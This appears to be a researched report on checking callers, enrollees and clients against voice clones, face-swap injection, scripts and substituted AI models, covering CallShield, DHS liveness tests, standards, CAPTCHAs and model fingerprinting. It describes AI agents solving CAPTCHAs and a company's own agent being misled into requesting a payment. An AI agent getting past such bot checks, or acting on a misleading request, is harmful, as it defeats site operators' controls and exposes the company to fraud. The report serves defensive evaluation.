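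People and software together were 88% accurate on ordinary speech, which is better than they did on six of the ten challenges. This is hard to explain, because the software's scores for ordinary speech were little better than guessing on the full dataset. The benefit of challenges is clearer in the results for people judging alone, whose accuracy rose from 52% on ordinary speech to an average of 75% across the ten challenges.

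Most callers said they would be willing to perform the ten challenges, which take about six seconds each. Talking over music requires a second device to play the music, so whispering or cupping a hand over the mouth would be easier to request on an ordinary call.

### How well people recognize current clones

Newer studies, which used no challenges, suggest that a familiar-sounding voice is weak evidence of identity. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker in roughly four out of five comparisons. They recognized only about 60% of AI-generated voices as artificial.

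Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners in *VIPBench* whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes for 69% of pairs of real recordings of the same person, and for 59% of pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of the same person's voice. An employee with these error rates who approved payments by recognizing callers' voices would reject almost a third of genuine callers and accept most clones.

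In 78% of these judgments, the listener could not name the speaker, so the director's colleagues might do better. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly recognized a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

People may also be growing more suspicious of real speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on fakes from 138 systems. Listeners identified 71.2% of fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The newer study drew some of its real clips from different collections, which could explain part of the fall. Listeners had the most trouble with fakes from commercial services, identifying only 61.3% of them.

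Accuracy was even lower in a small test with scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 clips to 22 people, who classified 37.5% correctly. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone the listeners might know.

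Training has had limited success. Players in Müller and Choong's study, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% to 71% but stopped improving after about 20 clips. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but not their ability to identify them.

### How well software recognizes current clones

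Software can do much better, but results vary widely between products. Podonos, which runs an independent leaderboard, tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 current generators. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report the results for 28 systems as of October 29. Two models from Neural Defend, the researchers' own company, came first with three errors each, or 99.93% accuracy. Pindrop scored 95%, Hive 84% and Reality Defender 71%. Reality Defender wrongly flagged 54% of the real speech it processed. Nine of the 11 models that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, close to guessing.

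The best scores may not carry over to the payments team's calls. The real clips come from three public speech collections, which companies may have used to train their detectors. Vendors can also see their result before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but no results for them have appeared yet.

Phone and video services process sound in ways that can hide signs of a fake. *RTCFake* (2026) presents 600 hours of speech sent through widely used calling platforms, for training and testing detectors. The platforms do not disclose how they process calls, which makes the processing hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Processing can also make a real voice seem fake. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) found that detectors can mistake harmless editing, such as software restoration of poor recordings, for synthesis. A director who uses software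 to clean up the sound from a bad microphone could therefore fail the check.

### Which challenges still have support

The best evidence supports talking over music or another voice and cupping a hand over the mouth, because both people and software did well on these challenges in PITCH. But those results date from 2024, and Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning services. None of the newer studies described here tested these challenges against a live voice converter from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether they still work.

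The case for using whispering as a challenge has weakened. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that newer generators increasingly support whispering, laughter and sighing, while most detection research still uses neutral read speech. These generators work from text, so their ability to whisper does not show that live voice converters can do it well. However, developers of live converters could use similar training material.

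In PITCH, singing was a borderline case for the software, and clapping, coughing and changes of accent or speed helped it little. PITCH did not test humming, so the only support for it here comes from D-CAPTCHA's test against a 2021 converter. Even if a caller sounds normal during a challenge, the team should call back on a number already on file.

### CallShield: an answer that depends on a key

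A phone call can also carry a challenge that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. In *CALLSHIELD*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) built a system in which two phones share a secret key and exchange messages hidden in the speech. It needs no internet connection or changes to the phone network.

If the director calls the payments team, the check goes as follows:

1. Her phone hides a start signal in her speech.
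2. The team's phone replies with a random challenge, which consists of a 64-bit nonce and a 64-bit session number.
3. Her phone uses the key and the challenge to calculate a 128-bit code, and hides it in her speech.
4. The team's phone does the same calculation. If the codes match, it accepts the call and sends a confirmation.

The software hides the messages by making small changes to the sound, which together are called a watermark. Each 40-millisecond slice of speech carries one bit, so the phones can send only 25 bits a second. Noise on the line can flip some bits, so the software expands the challenge and the code from 128 bits to 511 bits each. This lets the receiving phone correct up to 55 errors per message. Sending those two messages alone takes about 41 seconds. The whole check takes 63 seconds on average, and the two people talk normally during it.

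Rabhi and colleagues capped the delay the system adds to speech at 200 milliseconds, because longer delays cause echo and make people talk over each other. This cap does not apply to how long the full check takes. On a computer set up to resemble a phone, the software took about 12 milliseconds to hide each bit and 4 milliseconds to read it.

With clean audio, the check succeeded on the first try 86% of the time. If a message failed, the phones resent it up to twice with a stronger watermark, which raised the success rate to 99.2%. When the researchers distorted a fifth of the signal with noise, echo or filtering, the success rate was still at least 95%. They report a false acceptance rate of 0% for attackers without the key, which is expected because a random guess at the code has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right.

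These tests used recorded phone conversations and a simulated phone line. On real networks, compression might remove more of the watermark and cause more genuine calls to fail, but it would not help an attacker forge the code.

Better voice cloning does not weaken this check because the code depends on the key and the new challenge, not on the voice. An attacker who could whisper and sing in a perfect copy of the director's voice still could not calculate the code without the key.

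As with any key, the code does not show who is using the phone. A fraudster may also be able to relay the call by persuading the director to dial a false number for the payments team, then connecting her to the real team until the check succeeds. The code covers only the challenge and the session number, so it would not reveal the relay if her phone used the team's key and the watermark survived both lines. The code also omits the payee and the amount, so the team would still need her to approve the $250,000 payment itself.

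CallShield works only for callers who have already enrolled. Both sides need the software and must exchange a key before the call, for example when a customer registers with a bank. A caller who has not enrolled sends no start signal, and neither does an attacker who wants to avoid the check. The team would have to refuse payment instructions from both or verify the caller in some other way.

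## Independent tests of commercial liveness checks

Passkeys and CallShield work only for people who have enrolled, so the finance director has to be enrolled first. Many companies enroll people remotely. She photographs her ID card and takes a selfie, and software checks that the faces match and that the selfie shows a live person. Some companies use the same process to let people back into their accounts after they lose a phone. An attacker who passes these checks could register a passkey in her name and approve the $250,000 payment with a valid signature.

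Several companies sell liveness checks for this purpose, and the US Department of Homeland Security has compared their products on hundreds of people.

### How a scenario test works

The simplest way to test liveness software is to run it on a fixed collection of images. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but if the images are public, vendors may have trained their software on them. In a scenario test, the testers recruit volunteers and collect new images under conditions that imitate real use. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, note that scenario tests cost more and are harder to repeat.

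The department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally included a test of this kind for liveness checks. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, reports that 645 volunteers took part, with an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7 among the phones. The testers also attacked each system with fakes of rising cost:

- **Class A:** printed photos and videos replayed on a screen.
- **Class B:** masks and cutout photos, which take moderate effort.
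- **Class C:** fakes that need special hardware or more money.

The department published the results in 2026 under code names. Each vendor could choose whether to reveal its code name, and vendors with poor results have little reason to.

According to Incode, another vendor, the published false acceptance rate is the rate for the most successful type of fake in the system's worst class, not an average over all the fakes. If a system stops three types completely but accepts 13% of a fourth, its published rate is 13%. This is a sensible way to score security, because an attacker who knows which fake works best can use it every time.

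How to interpret a rate of 0% also depends on how many times the testers tried. For example, a fake that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row.

### Results of the 2025 Rally

The testers assessed six "active" and 12 "passive" systems. They ran the passive systems on images they had already collected, while volunteers went through the vendor's whole capture process for each active system. Active systems usually ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, but one of the six did not. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the vendor's announcement, describes its product as "entirely passive, requiring no gestures or user actions".

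The table shows the three strongest systems, with figures from the vendors and from a trade press report, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, in Biometric Update.

| System | Tested as | Worst-case false acceptance | False rejection | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhone | 20 seconds or less |
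| IDEMIA Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

Only IDEMIA and Paravision met every threshold the department set. Identy.io let no attack through but narrowly exceeded the 5% limit on false rejections because of its iPhone results. The next-best passive system after Paravision had a false acceptance rate of roughly 14%, about eight times Paravision's.

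Paravision describes its product as about ten times faster than the best active system, but its 2.3 seconds cover only the time the software took to process an image, while the active system's 23 seconds cover the whole transaction, including the time the volunteer spent taking the picture. The director would still have to take a selfie, so the difference for her would be smaller.

### Whether asking for an action helps

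Active systems seem to have done better on security overall. Three of the six met the threshold for false acceptance, compared with one of the 12 passive systems. But with so few systems, this could be luck. If the format made no difference, at least three of the four systems that met the threshold would be active about 8% of the time.

Two of the six active systems met the threshold for false rejections, compared with eight of the 12 passive systems. The active systems may have done worse partly because volunteers had to operate them themselves and could hold the phone badly or misunderstand an instruction.

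Neither comparison isolates the effect of a requested action. Active systems also control how the phone captures the picture, and that alone might help them detect a fake. The most secure active system required no gesture, so a system can stop fakes of this kind without one.

Two vendors, Aware and Incode, entered both active and passive systems, which allows a comparison of the formats with fewer differences between companies. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system stopped every class A and class B attack, while its passive system stopped every class C attack. Only Identy.io stopped everything, so Aware's active system must have missed some of the more expensive class C fakes, and its passive system some of the cheaper class A or B fakes. More expensive fakes are therefore not always harder to detect.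 Incode's passive system had the second-lowest false acceptance rate in its group, and its active system met three of four thresholds.

To find out whether gestures help, testers would need to run the same product on the same people with and without the gesture request. The test should also include live face swaps, because head turns and similar gestures are meant to expose flaws in generated video, which differ from the weaknesses of a printed photo or a mask.

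### Comparison with the previous round

In its previous round, in 2024, the department tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped all attacks. The worst system let through 88% of printed photos and screen replays, but the median was 2%.

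The active systems rejected many genuine users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports false rejection rates from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met that year's 3% limit. The median active system accepted only 85% of genuine users, while the median passive system made no errors. The comparison favors the passive systems, which, as Howard and colleagues note, processed well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision.

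The active systems wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 or older, compared with 9% of people aged 18 to 45. Paravision reports that some active systems still had higher error rates among older users in 2025. A finance director in her fifties may therefore be more likely to be wrongly rejected than the younger staff who test the system before the company buys it.

It is hard to tell whether the products improved between the rounds, because the fakes may have changed as well as the software. The department also raised the limit on false rejections from 3% to 5%, so a system could pass in 2025 with a result that would have failed in 2024. IDEMIA stopped every attack in 2024 but had a false acceptance rate of 3.3% in 2025. Paravision's rate fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. The earlier Paravision figure comes from Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness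 detection demo*.

To enroll, a genuine user has to pass a document check and a face match as well as the liveness check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the department evaluated 3,024 combinations of these checks, and that the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use.

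SAIC, whose laboratory works on these tests, also sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them. But the low acceptance rates are a practical problem for companies, because if half of genuine users fail, staff have to offer them another way in, which an attacker can also use.

### How light and phones change the results

Howard and colleagues studied how well passive systems handle ordinary conditions. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers with the same three phone models used in the Rally, then ran nine commercial systems on the pictures. Ngan, Grother and Hom had earlier tested passive software for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, but they did not examine lighting or automatic capture.

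The new study compared three situations. In the first two, staff guided the volunteer and reviewed the picture, once in office light and once in near darkness. In the third, the volunteer followed an app's instructions in good light, and the app took the picture automatically. The vendors had all set their software to reject about 1% of genuine users. A system passed if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

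| Situation | Systems that passed | Predicted false rejection rate, typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some results were far from these averages. One system made no errors on any phone in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. A director trying to recover her account in a dim hotel room could be rejected repeatedly because of the phone she owns. Another system rejected up to 44% of users even in office light.

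The absence of staff may not be the only reason for the effect of automatic capture. The light in that situation was warmer, and the app used different face-detection software on the iPhone and the Android phones, so it cropped the pictures differently. The difference in software also makes it hard to separate the effect of the phone's camera from that of the app.

Howard and colleagues measured only false rejections. Their study therefore cannot show whether the one system that passed in every situation is also good at stopping fakes, since software that accepted everyone would have scored perfectly. The researchers warn that operators may respond to complaints from genuine users by loosening the cutoff, which would let through more fakes even in good light. An attacker can also choose the phone and the lighting, so a buyer should ask for false acceptance rates under poor conditions as well.

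### Synthetic video that bypasses the camera

The Rally tested fakes that someone held up to a real camera, so its results do not cover injection attacks such as live face swaps. In its announcement, Identy.io stresses the threat of injection, says that liveness checks on already captured images are no longer sufficient, and promotes its own protection. Its 0% result in the Rally is not evidence that this protection works.

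Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker with a mask has to hold it up each time, but one who finds a way to feed video into a system can use that method repeatedly, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested commercial face-checking services from six cloud vendors and found that most had no deepfake detection. Some of the services with detection caught convincing fakes but missed poor ones. Most of the apps they tested that used these services were also vulnerable to deepfakes. The vendors confirmed the findings, and one said it had started work on deepfake detection.

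Many of the services asked the user to read out random digits or perform a random series of actions, but these challenges added very little security. One vendor advertised a check for whether the user's lips matched the words, but its service accepted a video in which the lips did not move. These results are from 2022 and do not show how the services perform today.

### Checking the camera instead of the face

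A face swap usually reaches a website through a virtual camera, so a verifier can try to detect the virtual camera and ignore the picture. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which the web page requests several changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate, then compares each request with what the camera did and how long it took. A physical camera often needs a moment to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one makes the change in software.

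No single reaction reliably gives a virtual camera away, because cameras, browsers and operating systems differ so much. The researchers, who work for the identity company Verigram, therefore trained a model on about 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Its AUC was above 0.9, but the error rates at fixed cutoffs were much less impressive:

| Attacks let through | Genuine users turned away |
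|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 sessions are attacks. At the most lenient of these cutoffs, the model would catch 90 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,445 genuine users, or 16 for every attack it caught. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues nevertheless describe the false alarm rate as low enough for a first screening step. That rate could be acceptable if a suspicious result only triggered another check, such as a callback, but not if it locked the user out. They also report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

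The method covers only virtual cameras, and an attacker can insert video at other points in the system. An attacker could also falsify the camera's replies. The researchers expect this to be more effort than it is worth in practice, which is plausible for a small online account but much less so for a $250,000 payment.

Another approach is to recognize the user's camera. Tiny imperfections in a camera's sensor leave a faint noise pattern in every picture. *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication* (Mukherjee and Mohanty, 2025) describes a system in which a bank calculates this pattern from 20 to 25 pictures when the customer registers, then looks for the same pattern at each login. A match score of 50 or more counts as the same camera.

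The researchers tested a laptop camera, a webcam and a phone. For each, they made a fake video from a photo taken with that camera. The fakes passed a simple liveness check based on blinking and eye movement, but all three failed the camera check. The laptop result was close, with the fake scoring 45.4 and the genuine picture 101.6, while the gaps were much wider for the other two cameras. Three cameras and one impersonated person are too few to estimate an error rate, and the fakes were finished videos, not live face swaps.

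The noise pattern is also not secret, because every photo taken with the camera contains it. Mukherjee and Mohanty argue that adding the pattern to a fake is difficult without access to the camera. If they are right, the check depends on that difficulty, and better tools could weaken it.

A camera with its own private key would avoid this weakness. It could sign each video together with a nonce from the verifier, and an attacker without the key could not sign a synthetic video. The camera would still sign a video of a fake shown on a screen, so the verifier would also need an ordinary liveness check. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider signed evidence from camera firmware technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection, so a payments team cannot yet assume that the director's camera has it.

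### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 30107 is the main international standard for detecting fakes shown to a camera. It does not define levels of attack or set a pass mark, according to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*, so laboratories have to choose their own. iBeta, a widely used American laboratory, requires that no attack succeed but often allows a false rejection rate of up to 15%. Its public reports confirm only that a product passed.

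This kind of certificate is easier to earn than a good result in the Rally. Paravision's product had no false acceptances or false rejections in iBeta's Level 2 test, but in the Rally its rates were 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Identy.io also had no errors at iBeta's first two levels, but it rejected 3.4% to 6% of genuine users in the Rally.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, does set limits. In 2021 it introduced maximum false acceptance rates of 15% for its lower level and 7% for its higher one, according to the change log in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024). It added deepfake video to the requirements in 2023. The program originally covered fingerprint and face readers on users' devices, and *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) also covers face checks for remote identity verification.

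Standards for injection attacks are newer. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, set out in CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), was the only one in operation in July 2026. It grades attacks by how hard they are to carry out. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) explains how the laboratory iBeta applies the specification. iBeta weights each attack by factors such as the time and expertise it needs. The "Substantial" level includes virtual cameras and software that imitates a phone. At the "High" level, testers also alter the phone's operating system so that a fake video replaces the camera's picture.

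If a new tool lets a beginner carry out an attack that once needed an expert, the attack's weight falls and it may move to a lower level. A product that passed the Substantial level two years ago might then face attacks that its test did not include. A product can stop an attack by any means, so a pass does not show that its deepfake detector works. CEN/TS 18099 also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, so a pass would not show how well a camera protects a signing key.

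ISO is using the European text as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It is still a working draft, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. The European standard ETSI 119 461, which covers identity checks in person and online, already requires injection testing and documented evidence of the results.

The payments team's company should therefore ask a vendor for its injection test results as well as its liveness certificate. It needs to know the test's level and date, which phones and browsers the laboratory used, and how many genuine users the product rejected at the same settings. If the vendor tested only its phone app, the result may not apply when the director enrolls through a browser on her laptop.

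## Experiments on telling people, scripts and AI models apart

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to keep scripts out. AI agents now solve many of these puzzles. Some researchers have reversed the idea by designing tests that a model should pass and a person should fail, while others try to identify which model is answering.

### CAPTCHAs in 2026

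CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, describe how machine learning models became able to read the distorted letters of early versions and then to solve puzzles in which people pick out pictures. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile therefore score visitors' behavior instead of setting puzzles. Other sites use interactive puzzles, in which visitors drag a slider into place or click icons in a given order.

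*CaptchaMind* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles. On a different set, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 56.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Special training on CAPTCHAs helped much more than general ability did. An openly available Qwen model solved 39.3% of the same puzzles before this training and 84.2% afterwards. The solver in *CaptchaMind*, also specially trained, solved 71.0% of puzzles taken from real websites.

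AI models' success varies a lot with the type of puzzle. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten types, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. On pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle of five types, including distorted text, but only 22% of those that required selecting icons and 26% of those that required rearranging a board.

A test that GPT-5.4 passes only 22% of the time still gives a site limited protection if visitors can try again. With three independent attempts, the model would get through about 53% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several newer models, which probably succeed more often.

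Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) that agents still had trouble with exact counting, continuous geometry and steps that must happen in order. They suggest that designers use these weaknesses to build harder puzzles. But their software, which requires a model to list the objects in a picture before it acts, had a first-try success rate 9 to 12 percentage points higher than an earlier solver's.

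An attacker can also relay a puzzle to a person. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point to services that solve CAPTCHAs for paying customers. A solved CAPTCHA is therefore weak evidence that a person made the request. Failure is also weak evidence of an attack, because the company's own authorized agent may have been unable to click the icons in order.

### aCAPTCHA: too fast for people

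Some sites, such as the social network Moltbook, are meant only for AI agents, but a person could join Moltbook by pretending to be an agent. Earlier reverse CAPTCHAs required visitors to decode a string or do a fixed calculation, which a ten-line script can do. Xu and colleagues wanted to exclude scripts as well as people.

Their test, aCAPTCHA, has three rounds with a limit of 15 seconds each:

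1. The server sends a dense technical report, about 500 words long on average, with a question about it.
2. A second report refers back to the first without repeating the answer, in phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous".
3. A third report refers back to both.

The reports scatter the important facts and correct early conclusions in later paragraphs, which should mislead software that searches for keywords. A script should fail because it cannot understand the text, a language model without tools because it cannot send its answers to the server, and a person because they run out of time.

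The researchers calculated a person's minimum time from published reading and typing speeds. Reading an average report takes about 136 seconds and typing the longest answer takes about 11, so a person needs at least 148 seconds per round, even without stopping to think. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds.

The researchers simulated 500 human attempts from similar estimates instead of testing real people, and none finished a round in less than about 80 seconds. The simulation assumes that people read every word. Someone who skimmed for the answer might be faster, though finishing in 15 seconds would be hard.

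The agent passed at most 65% of its 20 sessions, although Xu and colleagues describe it as completing the test "reliably". Twenty complete sessions would have contained 60 rounds, but they recorded only 47 because some sessions ended early after a wrong answer. Each of those sessions missed at most two rounds, so at least seven must have failed. The researchers also report a figure of 90%, which measures only whether the answers arrived in time.

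The paper includes a proof that clients without an agent's abilities will fail, but the proof assumes that such clients can rarely answer correctly within the time limit. An experiment would need to establish that assumption.

The prototype's 540 possible sessions also drew on only 180 questions with fixed answers, so a script with a list of those answers could pass every session. An operator would have to keep writing new reports and retiring the ones that attackers had seen.

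Progress in AI should make this test better at excluding unaided people, because models are getting faster and people are not reading any faster. CAPTCHAs, which are meant to exclude bots, became less effective as AI improved.

### Proof-of-Agentness: evidence that a model took part

In their October 2026 follow-up, Xu and Li, who both worked on aCAPTCHA, had the more modest aim of protecting services for agents from scripts that send junk requests at almost no cost. Running a language model costs money, so a service could require evidence that a model took part, much as a CAPTCHA requires some human attention.

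To create a challenge, the verifier picks facts at random and inserts them into a long report that a language model wrote in advance. The verifier calculates the right answer from those facts, so it doesn't have to run a model when a client connects. Creating and checking a challenge takes about a third of a millisecond.

In one example, the task is to read a 624-word laboratory report and say which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, the amount of a substance needed to halve an activity. The answer is CXCR4, which the report lists at 8.35, against 0.14 for GABA-A. The report also contains many other measurements and an early claim that the two receptors behave alike.

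The researchers gave the same 100 questions to eight language models, most of them small and inexpensive. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. They used an average of 1,647 tokens per answer, and their median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two scripts that matched keywords and simple sentence patterns scored 21% and 4%.

The script's score of 21% is too high for a test that allows retries, because with five independent attempts it would pass 69% of the time. If the service required three correct answers in a row, the script would pass less than 1% of the time and an average model about 90%.

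A determined attacker could probably write a better script. In the laboratory example, each value is in the same sentence as the name of its receptor, so a program written for that report could find the values. Xu and Li acknowledge that someone who knew their 40 report templates could answer using fixed rules, and they advise keeping the templates secret and replacing them regularly. An attacker might also pay once to have a model write the rules, then run the script for free.

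### Recognizing agents from their behavior

Xu and Li also tried to recognize agents without a challenge. Twelve people, several scripted bots and three agents made 720 visits to a test shopping site, where they had to put items such as a USB drive in the cart. The researchers measured 40 features, including window size, pointer movements, clicks and pauses, and trained four classifiers to label each visit as human, bot or agent.

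On 600 test visits, the classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average, and the best one made no mistakes. All the errors were mix-ups between bots and agents. Some of the bots used software made for agents, which made them harder to tell from agents.

The evidence about people is thin because only 24 of the test visits were human, all from four participants. The classifiers were also trained on the same bots and agents doing other shopping tasks, and all three agents used the same family of OpenAI models. The study shows that software can recognize familiar programs on a new task, but an unfamiliar agent may be much harder to recognize.

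### A person with a model at hand

A person can pass Proof-of-Agentness by pasting the report into a chatbot and copying the answer. This fits Xu and Li's definition, which requires only that a model's output helped to produce the response. The time limit in aCAPTCHA makes copying by hand difficult, but a person can give the whole test to an agent. Xu and colleagues accept this, and if a client passes, they treat it as an agent, whoever is directing it.

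Passing either test therefore shows that a model took part, but not who decided to make the request. If the $250,000 request came with a correct answer, the payments team could rule out a simple script, but the request could still have come from a thief's agent or from one of the team's own agents that had been misled.

A client can also use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script. If one test allows 1,000 requests, the client uses fewer than two tokens per request on average. The service could test more often, but honest agents would then use more tokens too.

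### How a model fingerprint works

Suppose the company has tested one model and allows only that model to prepare payments. It buys access through a reseller, which could save money by secretly running a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match those of the original models.

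A fingerprint test can detect such a substitution because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Bruckner asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

To check a service that claims to run Qwen3-Max, the company first collects 30 answers from a copy it trusts, then 30 from the service. It compares the two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the sets have no answer in common:

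JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here p and q are the proportions of each answer in the two sets. H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are.

Suppose the trusted copy answers 42 all 30 times. If the service answers 37 twice and 42 the other 28 times, the divergence is 0.03. If it answers 42 ten times and 47 twenty times, the divergence is 0.46. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence for a single question was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. A result of 0.03 therefore looks like the same model, and 0.46 looks like a substitute.

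One question is not enough, because several models favor the same number. Bruckner used ten tasks, such as naming a random color or flipping a coin, in four languages, and tried the 40 combinations on 165 models for $34.44. The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where the test accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine models.

| Combinations used | Queries per check, roughly | Equal error rate |
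|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

If ten of 1,000 services had swapped the model, the full test would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 72 honest ones. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which services to investigate than for accusing a provider.

The same model can also answer differently when another company runs it. When the trusted copy and the service came from different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so Bruckner's method does not cover these two models.

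### Naming the model from forty answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tried the harder task of picking out one model from a list of 94. The questions, such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet", call for one-word answers. Parikh recorded how often each model gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Unusual answers help most, since a model that outputs "petrichor" where most output "lavender" tends to do so again.

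Parikh's method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from 10 answers, 78.2% from 20 and 92.5% from 40, compared with 1.1% for guessing. With 40 answers to a slightly smaller set of questions, Bruckner's measure of distance was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for Parikh's method. One answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution.

Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when the model had received a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. Providers can add one without telling the customer, and billing records suggest that some do. The same one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7.

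Parikh then audited 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, asking each one 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20 and matched 92 of the services to the model they claimed to run.

One of the other four services advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. When asked its name, it usually answered Gemma 4, and it billed exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official version and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter no longer listed the service six days after Parikh reported it. Another of the four probably ran the right model with reasoning turned off, and the other two cases remain unresolved.

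The method always chooses a model from its list, so it labels any model not on the list as the closest match. A company that runs its own specially trained model would have to add that model to the list before the method could identify it.

### When only some answers come from a substitute

A provider can substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which makes the substitution harder to notice. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that sends 200 ordinary requests. The company running the test needs the claimed model's weights, the numbers that define it, to run its own copy.

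The copy calculates how improbable each returned answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable. The test estimates one setting for the whole batch to remove this shared effect, then counts the answers that are still extremely improbable. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it flags the service if it counts more than five in 200. The researchers chose this limit by running the genuine model under 19 legitimate configurations.

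Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers from Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

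More evidence barely improved the last result. When the provider replaced a quarter of the long answers, the test detected the substitution only 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. Mei and colleagues also excluded from the 26 any services that add their own system prompt. The test flagged one such service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

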